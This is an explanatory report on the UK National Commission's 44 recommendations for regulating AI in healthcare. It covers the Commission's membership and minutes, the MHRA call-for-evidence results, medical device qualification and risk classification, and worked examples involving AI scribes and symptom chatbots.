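# The UK National Commission's recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare

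## The Commission and the law it was asked to review

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was an expert panel that advised the United Kingdom's regulator of medicines and medical devices on artificial intelligence. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the panel in September 2025. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and ministers accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

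The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", as the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) puts it. Proportionate regulation matches the burden on a product to its risk. Lifecycle-based regulation continues through a product's updates and everyday use, instead of relying on one assessment before sale. System-wide regulation involves hospitals, professional bodies and the rest of the health service as well as the device regulator. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main proposals, which include supervised early use of new AI models, continuous monitoring of devices already in use, a way for the public to look up safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has promised a full plan for carrying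 out all 44 recommendations by spring 2027.

### Why the government wanted a commission

In its 10 Year Health Plan for England and its Life Sciences Sector Plan, the government committed to making the NHS the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world, supported by a new regulatory framework for medical devices. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), which invited views from the public, clinicians and industry, opens by citing both plans. Karin Smyth, a health minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the new framework would make the UK "the fastest and safest place" to bring such technology to market, and a hub for investment. The remit therefore combined patient safety with speed and industrial policy from the start, and the MHRA's shorthand for the goal, "safe, fast and trusted", reflects the same combination.

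The MHRA published a change programme for software and AI in 2023, followed, according to Computer Weekly, by a roadmap for medical technology regulation in January 2024 and an AI strategy that April. By the time the Commission launched, every stroke unit in England was using AI to help interpret brain scans, and half of hospital trusts were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer, according to the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The agency argued that AI needed new rules because more factors can change its performance, over time and between groups of patients, than can change that of a pill or a piece of hardware.

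The most immediate pressure came from AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The health service calls this ambient voice technology. Early tests suggested that scribes cut paperwork enough for emergency departments to see more people. The MHRA said that regulatory uncertainty was holding scribes back, and asked the Commission to look at them immediately, before its main work. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft had rolled out its scribe, Dragon Copilot, across the NHS in the month of the launch.

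It is unclear how much the Commission did about scribes in the interim. The summary minutes of its first six meetings do not mention scribes, but the summaries are short and the working groups met separately. According to *Board Committee updates* (Dash, 2026), the health department and NHS England were still discussing joint guidance on scribes when Denniston, the Commission's chair, briefed an NHS England board in May 2026.

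### Members and working groups

Alastair Denniston, a consultant eye doctor in Birmingham and professor of regulatory science, chaired the Commission. He also heads a national research centre on the regulation of AI and digital health. His deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. In that role, she promotes patient safety and investigates threats to it.

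The other commissioners included doctors, researchers, a lawyer and a regulator. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, a charity and think tank that was also the Commission's research partner. Neil Lawrence is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, Cathie Sudlow leads large population health studies in Edinburgh, and Richard Susskind is a lawyer known for his work on how AI will change the professions. Vish Ratnasuriya is a practising GP. Two members came from the United States. Brian Anderson leads the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, and Barry Stein is a radiologist at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. Ricardo Baptista Leite heads HealthAI, an international agency. Raymond Chua, the chief executive of Singapore's health products regulator, joined at the second meeting.

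The launch publicity made much of experts from Google and Microsoft. Neither company had an employee among the core commissioners named that day. Both took part through one of four working groups, whose members the MHRA listed in March 2026 in a document also titled *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*:

| Working group | Chair | Organisations listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
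| Cross-Whitehall | Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the MHRA | 13 | Health department, NHS England, Information Commissioner's Office, AI Security Institute |
| Devolved authorities | Cathie Sudlow | 10 | Scottish and Welsh governments, Northern Ireland's Department of Health |
| Health systems | Henrietta Hughes | 31 | General Medical Council, royal colleges, hospital trusts, Ada Lovelace Institute, National Voices |
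| Technology | Neil Lawrence | 31 | Google, Microsoft AI, Anthropic, Apple, Palantir, Philips, Heidi AI |

Companies with a direct commercial stake were well represented in the technology group, including Heidi AI and Microsoft, which both sell AI scribes. Fewer of the listed organisations exist to represent patients. The clearest example is National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities. The Commission reached patients mostly in other ways, including polling, public workshops and the call for evidence, which drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026.

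The Commission's remit was wider than device law, and the MHRA cannot act alone on most of the matters it covered. The call for evidence covered five questions: whether the present framework is sufficient, how to monitor what AI products are used for, how to check safety before and after sale, how to handle the overlap between regulators, and how to divide liability along the supply chain. The official page for the final report (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026) adds clinical practice and the governance of healthcare organisations.

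### What the commissioners discussed

The core group met monthly, and the MHRA published short summaries without votes or attributed opinions. The first meeting, on 15 October 2025, was largely introductory. The *Summary minutes* (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2025) show that commissioners received a paper on "what good looks like" and discussed safety, equity, public trust and competitiveness. In *Between Innovation and Integrity*, Ratnasuriya (2025) admitted to impostor syndrome and described the task as a question of "how we govern intelligence itself".

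The later agendas were more practical. On 20 November the group reviewed the health system's existing checks and agreed, according to the November minutes, that unclear liability was "a significant blocker" to adoption. On 15 December it discussed oversight after sale, including for AI products that companies sell directly to consumers. It also considered a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that might match human health professionals across many domains. The December minutes record that commissioners agreed regulation should prepare for such systems now.

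The meeting of 28 January 2026 now looks like the most consequential. Commissioners discussed approval before sale and agreed that some of the required evidence could come after sale instead, provided that oversight at that stage became stronger. The minutes also mention registries of devices and "master files" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products now run. In device and drug regulation generally, a master file lets a supplier lodge technical information with the regulator once, so that each firm building on the component need not obtain and submit it.

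In February the group considered "earned autonomy", under which developers with a good record would face a lighter process before sale. Members were divided on its merits and feasibility. The chair said the idea was meant to stimulate discussion and was not under active development, but the February minutes also record that small changes to the current system, already under significant strain, were unlikely to be enough. According to the March minutes, the commissioners discussed two connected ideas on 20 March. One was to accredit healthcare providers for "AI readiness", their ability to deploy and supervise AI safely, and to give accredited providers earlier access to new systems. The other was to make wider use of predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance how it will modify a device and test each modification. The April meeting was to cover professional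 practice and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision), and the May meeting was to cover the recommendations.

In March the chair still expected to publish in early summer, but the report appeared in September. The launch announcement had also mentioned a new rulebook in 2026, but the Commission produced advice on what a rulebook should contain. The MHRA and the government still have to write the rules.

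### How independent it was

The MHRA calls the Commission independent. Most commissioners held posts outside the agency, and the recommendations went out in the Commission's name, but the MHRA was also the regulator being advised, and it had established the Commission, hosted it and supplied its secretariat. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) describes Denniston as chairing it "on behalf of the MHRA". Tallon, the agency's chief executive, ran the working group of government departments and spoke at several of the monthly meetings. Paul Goldsmith, a non-executive director of the MHRA who chairs its Regulatory and Safety Committee, attended all six meetings with available minutes, although he was not on the membership list issued at launch.

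The MHRA is in turn an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, so it answers to ministers who had already committed to an AI-enabled NHS. The Commission was non-statutory, so no Act of Parliament gave it powers or obliged anyone to follow its advice. Industry also had good access. The technology trade body techUK (2026) wrote that it had engaged closely with both Denniston and Tallon over the year.

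None of this shows that the agency steered the conclusions, and the published minutes contain no sign that it did. The arrangement is closer to an expert advisory committee than to a public inquiry with its own staff, which probably matters most where the Commission recommends something for the MHRA itself, such as stronger powers. The close relationship had a practical benefit, since the people who would have to carry out the proposals helped to shape them. It also makes the government's acceptance less surprising. Tallon had said at the launch that the MHRA "will act on the recommendations", and in January, more than seven months before the Commission made them, he told commissioners that ministers would give the support needed to implement them.

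### The law on medical devices

The main law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which covers products from bandages to pacemakers, as well as software. It works in roughly five steps for an AI product in Great Britain.

Under the Regulations, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The manufacturer sets this *intended purpose* through what it states on the label, in the instructions and in its promotional material, and nearly everything else depends on it. If two companies built products on the same AI model, and one offered its product for detecting pneumonia and the other for filing X-rays in date order, only the first product would be a medical device.

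The Regulations sort most devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. A device's class depends on its intended purpose and a set of classification rules, and determines how much outside scrutiny the device receives. There is some dispute over how those rules should treat software and how much of it belongs in Class I.

Before selling most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that it has met the legal requirements, and nobody outside the company checks. For devices in higher classes, the manufacturer must go to an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA has authorised to assess devices. According to the MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), the approved body examines the clinical evidence, risk management, manufacturing and quality systems, labelling and instructions for use.

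**Registration.** The manufacturer then registers the device with the MHRA and may place it on the market. The MHRA does not ordinarily test or approve each device, although it does so for medicines. It supervises the approved bodies and keeps the register, which can include a Class I product based on the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the requirements.

**Duties after sale.** The manufacturer must keep monitoring how its device performs once it is on sale, which the law calls *post-market surveillance*. Regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 made these duties more explicit. A manufacturer must now have a surveillance system and follow a written plan. It must report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them and report its conclusions. It must look for significant increases in less serious incidents that it need not report individually, take corrective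 action and send safety notices to affected customers. It must also write up its findings in a report whose form depends on the device's risk class. The regulations place these duties on manufacturers, not hospitals, although a hospital that uses a device may well hold the best evidence of how it behaves.

Northern Ireland follows EU device regulations because of its access to both the UK and EU markets, and a product needs a CE certificate and mark to go on sale there. Great Britain's 2002 rules began as the UK's version of EU directives that the EU has since replaced, so the two sets of rules now differ. A change to device law in Great Britain would not by itself change the law in Northern Ireland. The Commission's minutes accurately refer to an ambition for "Great Britain", while ministers tend to refer to the UK.

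### Who regulates what

Device law covers the product, while other bodies deal with the research behind it, the money spent on it and the people and organisations that use it.

- The MHRA regulates medical devices across the UK, supervises approved bodies, receives reports of incidents and enforces the rules.
- The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates whether a technology is useful for the NHS, and a recommendation from NICE opens the way to funding and national use, as the MHRA's *Non-technical summary* (2025) explains.
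- The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects hospitals, GP practices and other providers in England, so it judges the care and its management and leaves the product to the MHRA.
- The Health Research Authority oversees health research, including studies that test AI on NHS patients or their data; HRA (2025) announced at the launch that it would support the Commission alongside other regulators.
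- NHS England sets national standards for digital technology, including clinical safety standards, while hospital trusts and GP practices choose what to buy and answer for how their staff use it.

Professional regulators such as the General Medical Council oversee individual clinicians, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and have their own inspectors, which is one reason the Commission had a working group for them.

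### One device, from developer to patient

Suppose a small company builds software that examines a photograph of a mole and advises a GP whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The software is a medical device because the company's stated intended purpose for it is medical. Assume it falls in one of the middle risk classes.

The company needs evidence that the software works. If it runs a study with NHS patients, it seeks approval through the Health Research Authority, and it draws up a data-sharing agreement and a data protection assessment with the hospitals that supply the photographs. It submits the results, its risk analysis and its quality procedures to an approved body. If the approved body finds them adequate, it issues a certificate. The company then registers the device with the MHRA and can sell it in Great Britain. To sell it in Northern Ireland as well, the company needs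 the CE certificate.

Once a product can legally be sold, each NHS organisation still has to decide whether to buy it. NICE may evaluate the product, and a favourable verdict would help. A GP practice that buys the software checks it against NHS safety standards, connects it to the practice's records and trains staff. From then on, the Care Quality Commission can look at how the practice manages the tool, and the General Medical Council can hold a doctor to account for relying on it carelessly.

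Suppose the software classifies a melanoma as harmless, the GP accepts the advice, and the patient is diagnosed months late. The GP can report the case through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for suspected problems with medicines and devices. Once the company learns of the incident, it must report it to the MHRA, investigate, and correct the product or warn its other customers if the fault is likely to recur. If nobody connects the late diagnosis with the software, the company may never learn of the error, and the MHRA will have no report to act on.

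If the company changed one sentence in its paperwork to offer the same camera software only for storing dated photographs of moles in the patient's record, with no advice, the software would no longer have a medical purpose. Data protection law and NHS standards would still apply, but the company would not need a risk class, an approved body or device registration, and it would not have to report incidents to the MHRA.

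## What the Commission found wrong with current regulation

The Commission's main criticism was that current regulation depends too much on judging a product once, before it goes on sale. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade news report that quotes the Commission at length, the commissioners thought existing approaches mostly suited "more static" products, which can be judged reliably in a single assessment. A thermometer, for example, does not change after it leaves the factory and works much the same way in every hospital, whereas an AI product may change soon after launch, perform better in one hospital than in another, and depend on the data, staff and working habits around it.

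Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulation had historically rested on four assumptions, all of which AI would change significantly. One was that development takes a very long time. Medicines take many years to reach the market, but AI products are developed much faster.

The Commission also objected that many companies declare their own AI software to be low-risk, which limits understanding of its risks and benefits. It found that once a product is in use, frontline staff can bear most of the responsibility for its safety with too little support. These problems would remain even if the MHRA assessed every new version of every product, so the Commission asked for changes across the health service as well as in device law.

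### Why one assessment can miss problems

**Updates.** Manufacturers need to update AI models to keep them accurate. Suppose the company with the mole-checking software retrains its model on thousands of new photographs, mostly of pale skin. As a result, the new version finds more melanomas overall but misses more of them on dark skin. The approved body tested the old version, so it would not have found the new weakness. Delaying an update can also harm patients, who go without the improvement while assessors examine it. This delay also concerned the Commission, which described timely updating as best practice and said that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily". It expected the problem to grow as devices become more adaptive, because assessors will find it harder to identify and check changes before sale.

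An AI tool's results can get worse when it is used with different patients or equipment, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, a company might test a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays from one hospital's modern machines. If a second hospital has older machines that produce grainier images, the tool could mistake some of the grain for tumours.

The mix of patients affects how often the tool's warnings are right, even if the equipment is identical. Suppose the tool detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of people without cancer. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, it would flag 180 people with cancer and 80 without it among every 1,000 patients, so about 69% of its warnings would be right. In a group where only 2% have cancer, it would flag 18 people with cancer and 98 without it among every 1,000, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right.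 A doctor in the second setting should therefore respond to a warning quite differently.

An AI system's performance can also change within one hospital over time, as the hospital replaces scanners or starts to treat different patients. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said in the MHRA's announcement of the recommendations that performance "can change once systems are in routine use". His company monitors AI in the NHS, so it has unusually direct experience of the problem but would also gain from a requirement for continuous monitoring.

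Tests of an AI program's accuracy would miss two problems that can arise when hospitals use it. The first is that nobody may be available to act on its results. For example, a program might look for bleeding on brain scans and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The hospital that tested it has a radiologist reading the list day and night, but if a smaller hospital has nobody reading it between midnight and eight in the morning, a correct alert at one o'clock makes no difference for seven hours. The second problem is that staff may change how they work because of the software. Radiologists who have found it reliable for months may look less carefully at the scans it does not flag, a tendency known as automation bias.

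Generative models, which produce new text or images, are harder to test than programs that sort scans into "suspicious" and "clear", because they can give different answers to the same request. A tester can run a fixed set of scans through a sorting program and count the errors. But a generative assistant that reads a patient's record and suggests possible causes of chest pain may include a blood clot in the lung the first time and omit it the second, or give a different list because the GP typed "breathless" instead of "short of breath". The tester has to sample many outputs, compare each with a range of acceptable answers, and guess how doctors will phrase their requests. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, said that generative AI can "behave differently in different circumstances" and can evolve after its initial deployment, so regulators cannot rely on a single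 approval.

The Commission's account simplifies the present law a little, because manufacturers already have to monitor devices on sale. But much of that monitoring depends on somebody noticing and reporting an incident, and a gradual fall in accuracy may never produce a single event that a nurse or doctor recognises as a device failure.

### The call for evidence

The MHRA tested opinion on these problems through a public call for evidence, which ran from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. Anyone could respond, in the UK or abroad, and the MHRA's question paper told people that they did not need technical knowledge. Every question was optional. Four of the eight policy questions were multiple choice:

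- How much does the UK's framework for regulating AI in healthcare need to change?
- Is the framework sufficient in each of five areas: safety and performance standards, data privacy and governance, transparency, requirements for clinical evidence, and surveillance after sale?
- Is its effect on innovation too restrictive, about right or too loose?
- Can existing law establish who is liable when AI is involved in harm?

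The other four questions invited written answers of up to 500 words. They asked how to give the NHS fast access to safe and effective AI, how to manage surveillance of AI products after sale, how to share responsibility for safe use, and who should be liable after a bad outcome. Respondents could also upload documents.

In June, the MHRA (2026) published a summary of the 761 responses. Of these, 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, while 12 respondents did not say which they were. The summary gives the shares as 68% and 32%, based on the 749 who answered that question. Its other percentages probably also exclude respondents who skipped the question, so multiplying them by 761 could overstate the number of respondents.

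Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individual respondents. Among the organisations, 37% were industry bodies or healthcare providers. Of the respondents who described their organisation's work, 62% said it did not develop healthcare AI, 21% said it had products in development and 16% said it had products on the market. The published list of contributors includes Microsoft, Siemens Healthineers, the British Medical Association, Privacy International and individual GP practices. Some contributors also sat on the working groups, which gave them another way to reach the commissioners.

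### What respondents said

On the first question, 50% of respondents chose "significant reform", which the question paper defined as meaning that the framework "requires substantial changes". Another 21% chose "complete overhaul", defined as meaning that it "should be replaced entirely". About seven in ten respondents therefore wanted at least substantial change, but most of them did not want to replace the framework.

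Patients and the public wanted more radical change than the other groups, with 34% choosing significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul. Among healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry, between 54% and 59% chose significant reform. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* mistakenly presents the 34% and 35% as the views of all respondents, which makes the demand for an overhaul look much stronger than it was.

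In each of the five areas, most respondents overall thought the framework was insufficient. The table gives overall figures from HTN and the MHRA, along with the lowest and highest results among the four main groups.

| Area | All respondents who thought the framework insufficient | Range across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58–81% |
| Transparency | 71% | 54–83% |
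| Surveillance after sale | 65% | 61–68% |
| Requirements for clinical evidence | 61% | 57–65% |
| Data privacy and governance | 61% | 37–82% |

The 65% are respondents who said the current framework was insufficient, and some may have said so because the rules were unclear or badly organised rather than because they wanted more surveillance. However, the written answers suggest that many people did want more. They asked for continuous monitoring, checks on performance in real clinical settings and ways to detect gradual deterioration.

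The groups differed most over data. Among patients and the public, 82% thought the rules on privacy and governance were insufficient, including 57% who held that view strongly. In industry, 37% thought the rules were insufficient and 48% were satisfied with them. On safety standards, 46% of patients and the public strongly disagreed that the framework was sufficient, compared with 5% of industry.

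Respondents also disagreed about whether the framework was too loose or too restrictive. Among patients and the public, 77% called it somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it somewhat or too restrictive. Healthcare professionals were more likely to choose loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while healthcare providers were more likely to choose restrictive (48%) than loose (38%). The wording of the question may have exaggerated the conflict. Its single scale ran from "stifles innovation" to "risks patient safety", so a hospital manager who thought the rules delayed good products and did too little to stop bad ones could not say both. The question made respondents choose between innovation and safety, although Denniston and Hughes wrote in their foreword to the summary that the challenge was to achieve them together.

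Liability drew criticism from every group, with between 77% and 88% saying that the law had gaps or was unfit for AI.

The written answers were more specific about the problems. Some respondents wanted clearer guidance on which software counts as a medical device and on how manufacturers should document successive versions. Others said poor coordination between regulators or slow NHS purchasing was holding up useful products. Providers said it was difficult to report incidents consistently across settings. There was strong support for keeping a human clinician responsible for decisions, and there were repeated calls for staff training. Some people questioned whether AI belonged in certain kinds of care at all.

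Respondents' demand for continuous monitoring is in tension with their warning that surveillance should not give companies inappropriate access to confidential data. Continuous monitoring requires manufacturers to learn how their products perform on real patients, which may mean access to records or at least to results drawn from them. A system that satisfied those who wanted monitoring could easily alarm those concerned about confidentiality, especially patients, who were the group most worried about data.

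### How much weight the answers can bear

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the country, the NHS workforce or the AI industry. People with a strong view, a professional interest or a bad experience are more likely to respond. The overall figures also depend on the mix of respondents, and a larger share of patients would probably have raised support for a complete overhaul above 21%. A royal college with thousands of members counted as one response, as did a member of the public. The Commission's polling and public workshops are a better guide to what the public thinks.

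According to the summary, healthcare professionals had limited awareness that the Yellow Card scheme already covers medical devices, including those with AI. One professional asked for a central reporting system that "mirrors" Yellow Card to collect errors and misdiagnoses. A scheme that clinicians do not know about is failing in practice, but publicity might fix that more cheaply than new law. Some of the criticism may also reflect experience under earlier surveillance rules, since the June 2025 rules were only six months old when the call opened.

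The written answers are even harder to weigh, because the summary mostly attributes them to "some" or "many" respondents without giving counts. The MHRA described the summary as neutral and descriptive, and said it did not represent conclusions about how well the current system performs. The trade body techUK gave its members a similar caution, but noted that industry's priorities were well represented.

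A consultation like this is a good way to learn what problems people meet in their work and where their interests conflict. Its results are most persuasive where groups with opposing interests agree. Majorities in all four groups, including industry, thought the current requirements for surveillance and evidence were insufficient, even though manufacturers would bear much of the cost of tightening them. Self-selection does not easily explain this agreement, which supports the Commission's diagnosis better than the larger figure of 73% on safety standards, where patients and industry were much further apart.

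The call for evidence gathered opinions and did not measure how often AI devices in the NHS have lost accuracy, or how many patients have been harmed as a result. The case against relying on a single assessment rests mainly on how the technology works, but the responses also show that people who build, buy and use it largely recognise the problem.

### Reform or overhaul

In its summary, the MHRA reported a "strong consensus for significant regulatory reform". That is fair if it means substantial change of some kind, but only half of respondents chose significant reform, and patients were almost evenly split between it and full replacement. The MHRA (2026) used milder wording in the accompanying press release, reporting broad agreement that existing approaches "need to be adapted".

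The Commission recommended reforming the current framework rather than replacing it entirely, so "overhaul", in the sense presented to respondents, describes its proposals poorly. HTN reports that the proposals would update the definition of a medical device, improve how regulators classify products by risk, and add new routes to market and new duties. The MHRA's page for the final report refers to a framework that "evolves alongside the technology itself". The law firm Browne Jacobson had read the consultation in the same way, and the headline finding of its *AI in healthcare* is that significant reform is needed "but not a complete overhaul".

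"Substantial reform" is the fairest short description of the proposals, and it matches the most popular answer in the call for evidence. In February, the commissioners recorded that small changes were unlikely to be enough, and their 44 recommendations include new enforcement powers and new expectations of hospitals.

On some points, the Commission's conclusion is firmer than the consultation responses justify. The responses give good support for lifecycle regulation. They also support a system-wide approach, since people in every group asked for clearer roles, better training or stronger governance. Respondents of all kinds also liked the idea of "proportionate" regulation, but they probably meant different things by it. A company that finds the rules restrictive probably hopes for less work on most products, while a patient who finds them loose probably expects more checks. The Commission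 proposes matching scrutiny to risk, which gives both sides something but leaves the MHRA to settle the disagreement each time it decides how risky a type of product is.

The main gaps and the remedies proposed for them, as HTN and the MHRA describe them, are as follows.

| Gap | Type of remedy |
|---|---|
| One assessment before sale cannot show how a new model will behave in practice | Staged authorisation, with close supervision at first, and wider use of regulatory sandboxes |
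| The framework makes timely updates difficult | Ways for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance |
| Performance varies between places and over time | Continuous monitoring and more regular performance reports |
| Safe use depends on staff and organisations | A toolbox for AI readiness, and contracts that divide duties between manufacturer and provider |
| Many companies declare their own software low-risk | A clearer definition of a medical device and better risk classification |
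| Problems go unreported, or companies break the rules | An improved Yellow Card scheme, more sharing of information, and fines |
| Patients cannot easily find out about a product's safety | A public search for safety information, including adverse incidents |

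## Which health software counts as a medical device, and in which risk class

*Qualification* is the decision about whether a piece of health software is a medical device, and *classification* is the choice of a risk class for software that qualifies. Software that doesn't qualify falls outside device law. A maker can sell a qualifying product below Class IIa on its own declaration, but from Class IIa upwards the product needs an approved body's certificate.

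The company first decides for itself whether its software is a medical device and which risk class it belongs in, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome. AI makes these decisions harder because the law classifies a product by its purpose, and a single language model can transcribe a conversation, summarise it and suggest a diagnosis.

### The tests in current law

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), which applies the law to AI scribes, explains that software is not a device just because it contains a particular technology, such as a large language model, or is used in a hospital. For example, software that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen is not a device, even if a doctor consults it before making a diagnosis, because the doctor still relies on their own knowledge.

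A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from medical device law if the company's website or sales presentation implies that the product can diagnose disease.

Great Britain still classifies medical devices using rules from a 1993 EU directive. Two of them matter most for software like this, which the rules treat as an "active" device. Rule 10 puts a product in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I.

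The risk class therefore depends heavily on what counts as "direct diagnosis". The MHRA applies the term to software that provides a diagnosis by itself or gives decisive information for making one, and to software whose maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. Products that patients use themselves may qualify just by indicating what might be wrong.

Class I is the default for medical software that no other rule covers, so a product can be in Class I without anyone having found it to be low-risk. The rules have historically focused on physical harm, whereas software more often causes harm indirectly, for example by reassuring a patient who should have seen a doctor.

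### What a Class I declaration tells the regulator

According to HTN, the Commission thought that some AI products now self-declared as Class I may need more oversight than self-registration before deployment. The MHRA's register cannot show how many self-declared Class I products belong in a higher class, because that requires examining each one.

Some manufacturers share the concern. ABHI, a trade body for health technology companies, told the MHRA in its response to the call for evidence that enforcement among self-declared products had been "especially low-visibility". It argued that regulation "loses its levelling function" without credible enforcement. A company that pays for proper testing is at a disadvantage if its competitor can skip it unnoticed. Since trade bodies more often ask for lighter rules, ABHI's complaint is fairly persuasive evidence that the problem is real.

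NHS purchasing may have encouraged companies to declare products as Class I. According to MedDeviceGuide, a blog on device regulation that cites the Royal College of Physicians, the NHS previously expected companies on its registry of AI scribe suppliers to hold a Class I registration. A company could therefore have registered a product to reach NHS customers, whether or not it met the legal definition of a device. Buyers could easily have misread the registration as a sign that the MHRA had checked the product.

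### Two scribes in the same consultation

Suppose a 62-year-old smoker tells her GP that she has had a cough for six weeks and has lost weight. She also mentions that penicillin gives her a rash. A basic AI scribe turns the conversation into a short note, which the GP corrects and saves. A more advanced one writes the same note and adds a chest infection and lung cancer as possible diagnoses.

Under the MHRA's guidance, the plain scribe is not a medical device, but the one that does more is. The agency gives nine examples, and the table covers most of them.

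| What the scribe does | Medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises the conversation for a clinician to review | No | It only does administrative work |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No | It matches words to codes and deduces nothing |
| Drafts a discharge letter, using information already in the patient's record | No | It presents existing information for review |
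| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes | It has a diagnostic feature, whatever the disclaimer |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes | The maker's claim gives it a medical purpose |
| Saves notes and orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes | It makes and acts on clinical judgements |

A small difference in what a scribe does can determine whether it counts as a medical device. If the GP says "type 2 diabetes", the scribe can offer the matching code and remain outside device law. It would probably qualify as a device if it deduced the diagnosis from a mention of thirst and a particular medicine.

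The class of the scribe that lists possible diagnoses is less certain. The MHRA puts software in Class IIa if it estimates the probability of a disease and clinicians are meant to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment. A list of possible diagnoses is close to this, so the scribe probably belongs in Class IIa. But the company could argue that the list is only a prompt, that the GP already had both conditions in mind, and that the information is therefore not "decisive". If the company accepts its own argument, it can declare the product Class I and start selling it, and nobody outside the company may ever check the argument.

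How a company advertises its software can matter as much as what the software does. If two companies sold identical summarising tools and only one advertised better diagnosis, that company's tool would be a medical device, probably in Class IIa, because the company had claimed that it supports a clinician's diagnostic work. The distinction makes sense because a GP who believes that a tool guides diagnosis may well check its notes less carefully, or read more into what it includes and leaves out.

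A plain scribe that uses generative AI may occasionally insert a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The MHRA holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. It expects manufacturers to design products that keep to their stated purpose, and to recheck the device rules whenever they change a product. The guidance describes the agency's thinking on current law and is not itself legally binding. It predates the Commission's proposals and does not implement them.

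### TORTUS and Numan

Two companies brought similar problems to a workshop held on 5 February 2026 by the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme for trying out rules on real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the discussion among regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives. The workshop was a structured discussion, though the MHRA called it a simulation, and it did not measure how either product performed. The views below are those of the delegates, not MHRA policy.

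TORTUS makes a scribe that transcribes consultations, picks out the clinically relevant information and arranges it in notes and letters. At the time of the workshop, the company had declared it a Class I device. As described, it resembles products that the MHRA's later guidance places outside device law, but whether it falls outside that law would depend on the company's full claims. The delegates wanted to find out when documentation becomes support for a clinical decision. They noted that no established standards existed for benchmarking scribes, and that closer integration with patient records could make a scribe's errors more serious.

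Delegates also described a "reliance bias paradox", a form of automation bias in which clinicians stop checking a scribe's notes because it has proven accurate. This is a problem for the current approach because the MHRA, in its examples of products outside device law, assumes that a clinician reviews the output.

Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and not as a medical device. The company planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Delegates thought that Nu might reach the boundary of what counts as a medical device once it began interpreting a person's own medical data, or once the company claimed that Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They could not say exactly where the boundary lay. For example, they were unsure whether telling a user that she has low iron is a diagnosis, as telling her she is anaemic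 would be.

Delegates' answers also depended on context. They felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which sounds like a lifestyle tip, could become medical advice if the user was taking medication for obesity. They listed verbs that tend to suggest a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe", but warned that single words cannot settle the question.

Delegates thought that a product stating "You have this disease" would probably qualify as a device, but did not think the same of "You may have this disease", because the second wording leaves the decision to the user. This distinction looks weak, because a company could avoid having its product classed as a device by adding "may" to every answer. It also fits poorly with the MHRA's guidance, in which suggesting diagnoses makes a scribe a device, and giving an indicative diagnosis can be enough to put a product for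 patients in a higher class. The delegates' proposal to look at what a product does and what could go wrong is stronger.

### Chatbots without a stated medical purpose

The woman with the cough might ask a general-purpose chatbot about her symptoms before she sees her GP. If the company selling it markets it as an assistant for any task and makes no medical claims, the chatbot generally has no medical purpose in law, even if it gives her the same list of diagnoses as the regulated scribe. If a small company offered the same answers in an app called a symptom checker, the app would be a medical device.

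The workshop delegates wanted makers of regulated tools to build in limits, such as refusing to answer questions outside the tested use. They saw that these limits could drive patients to general chatbots that have none, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

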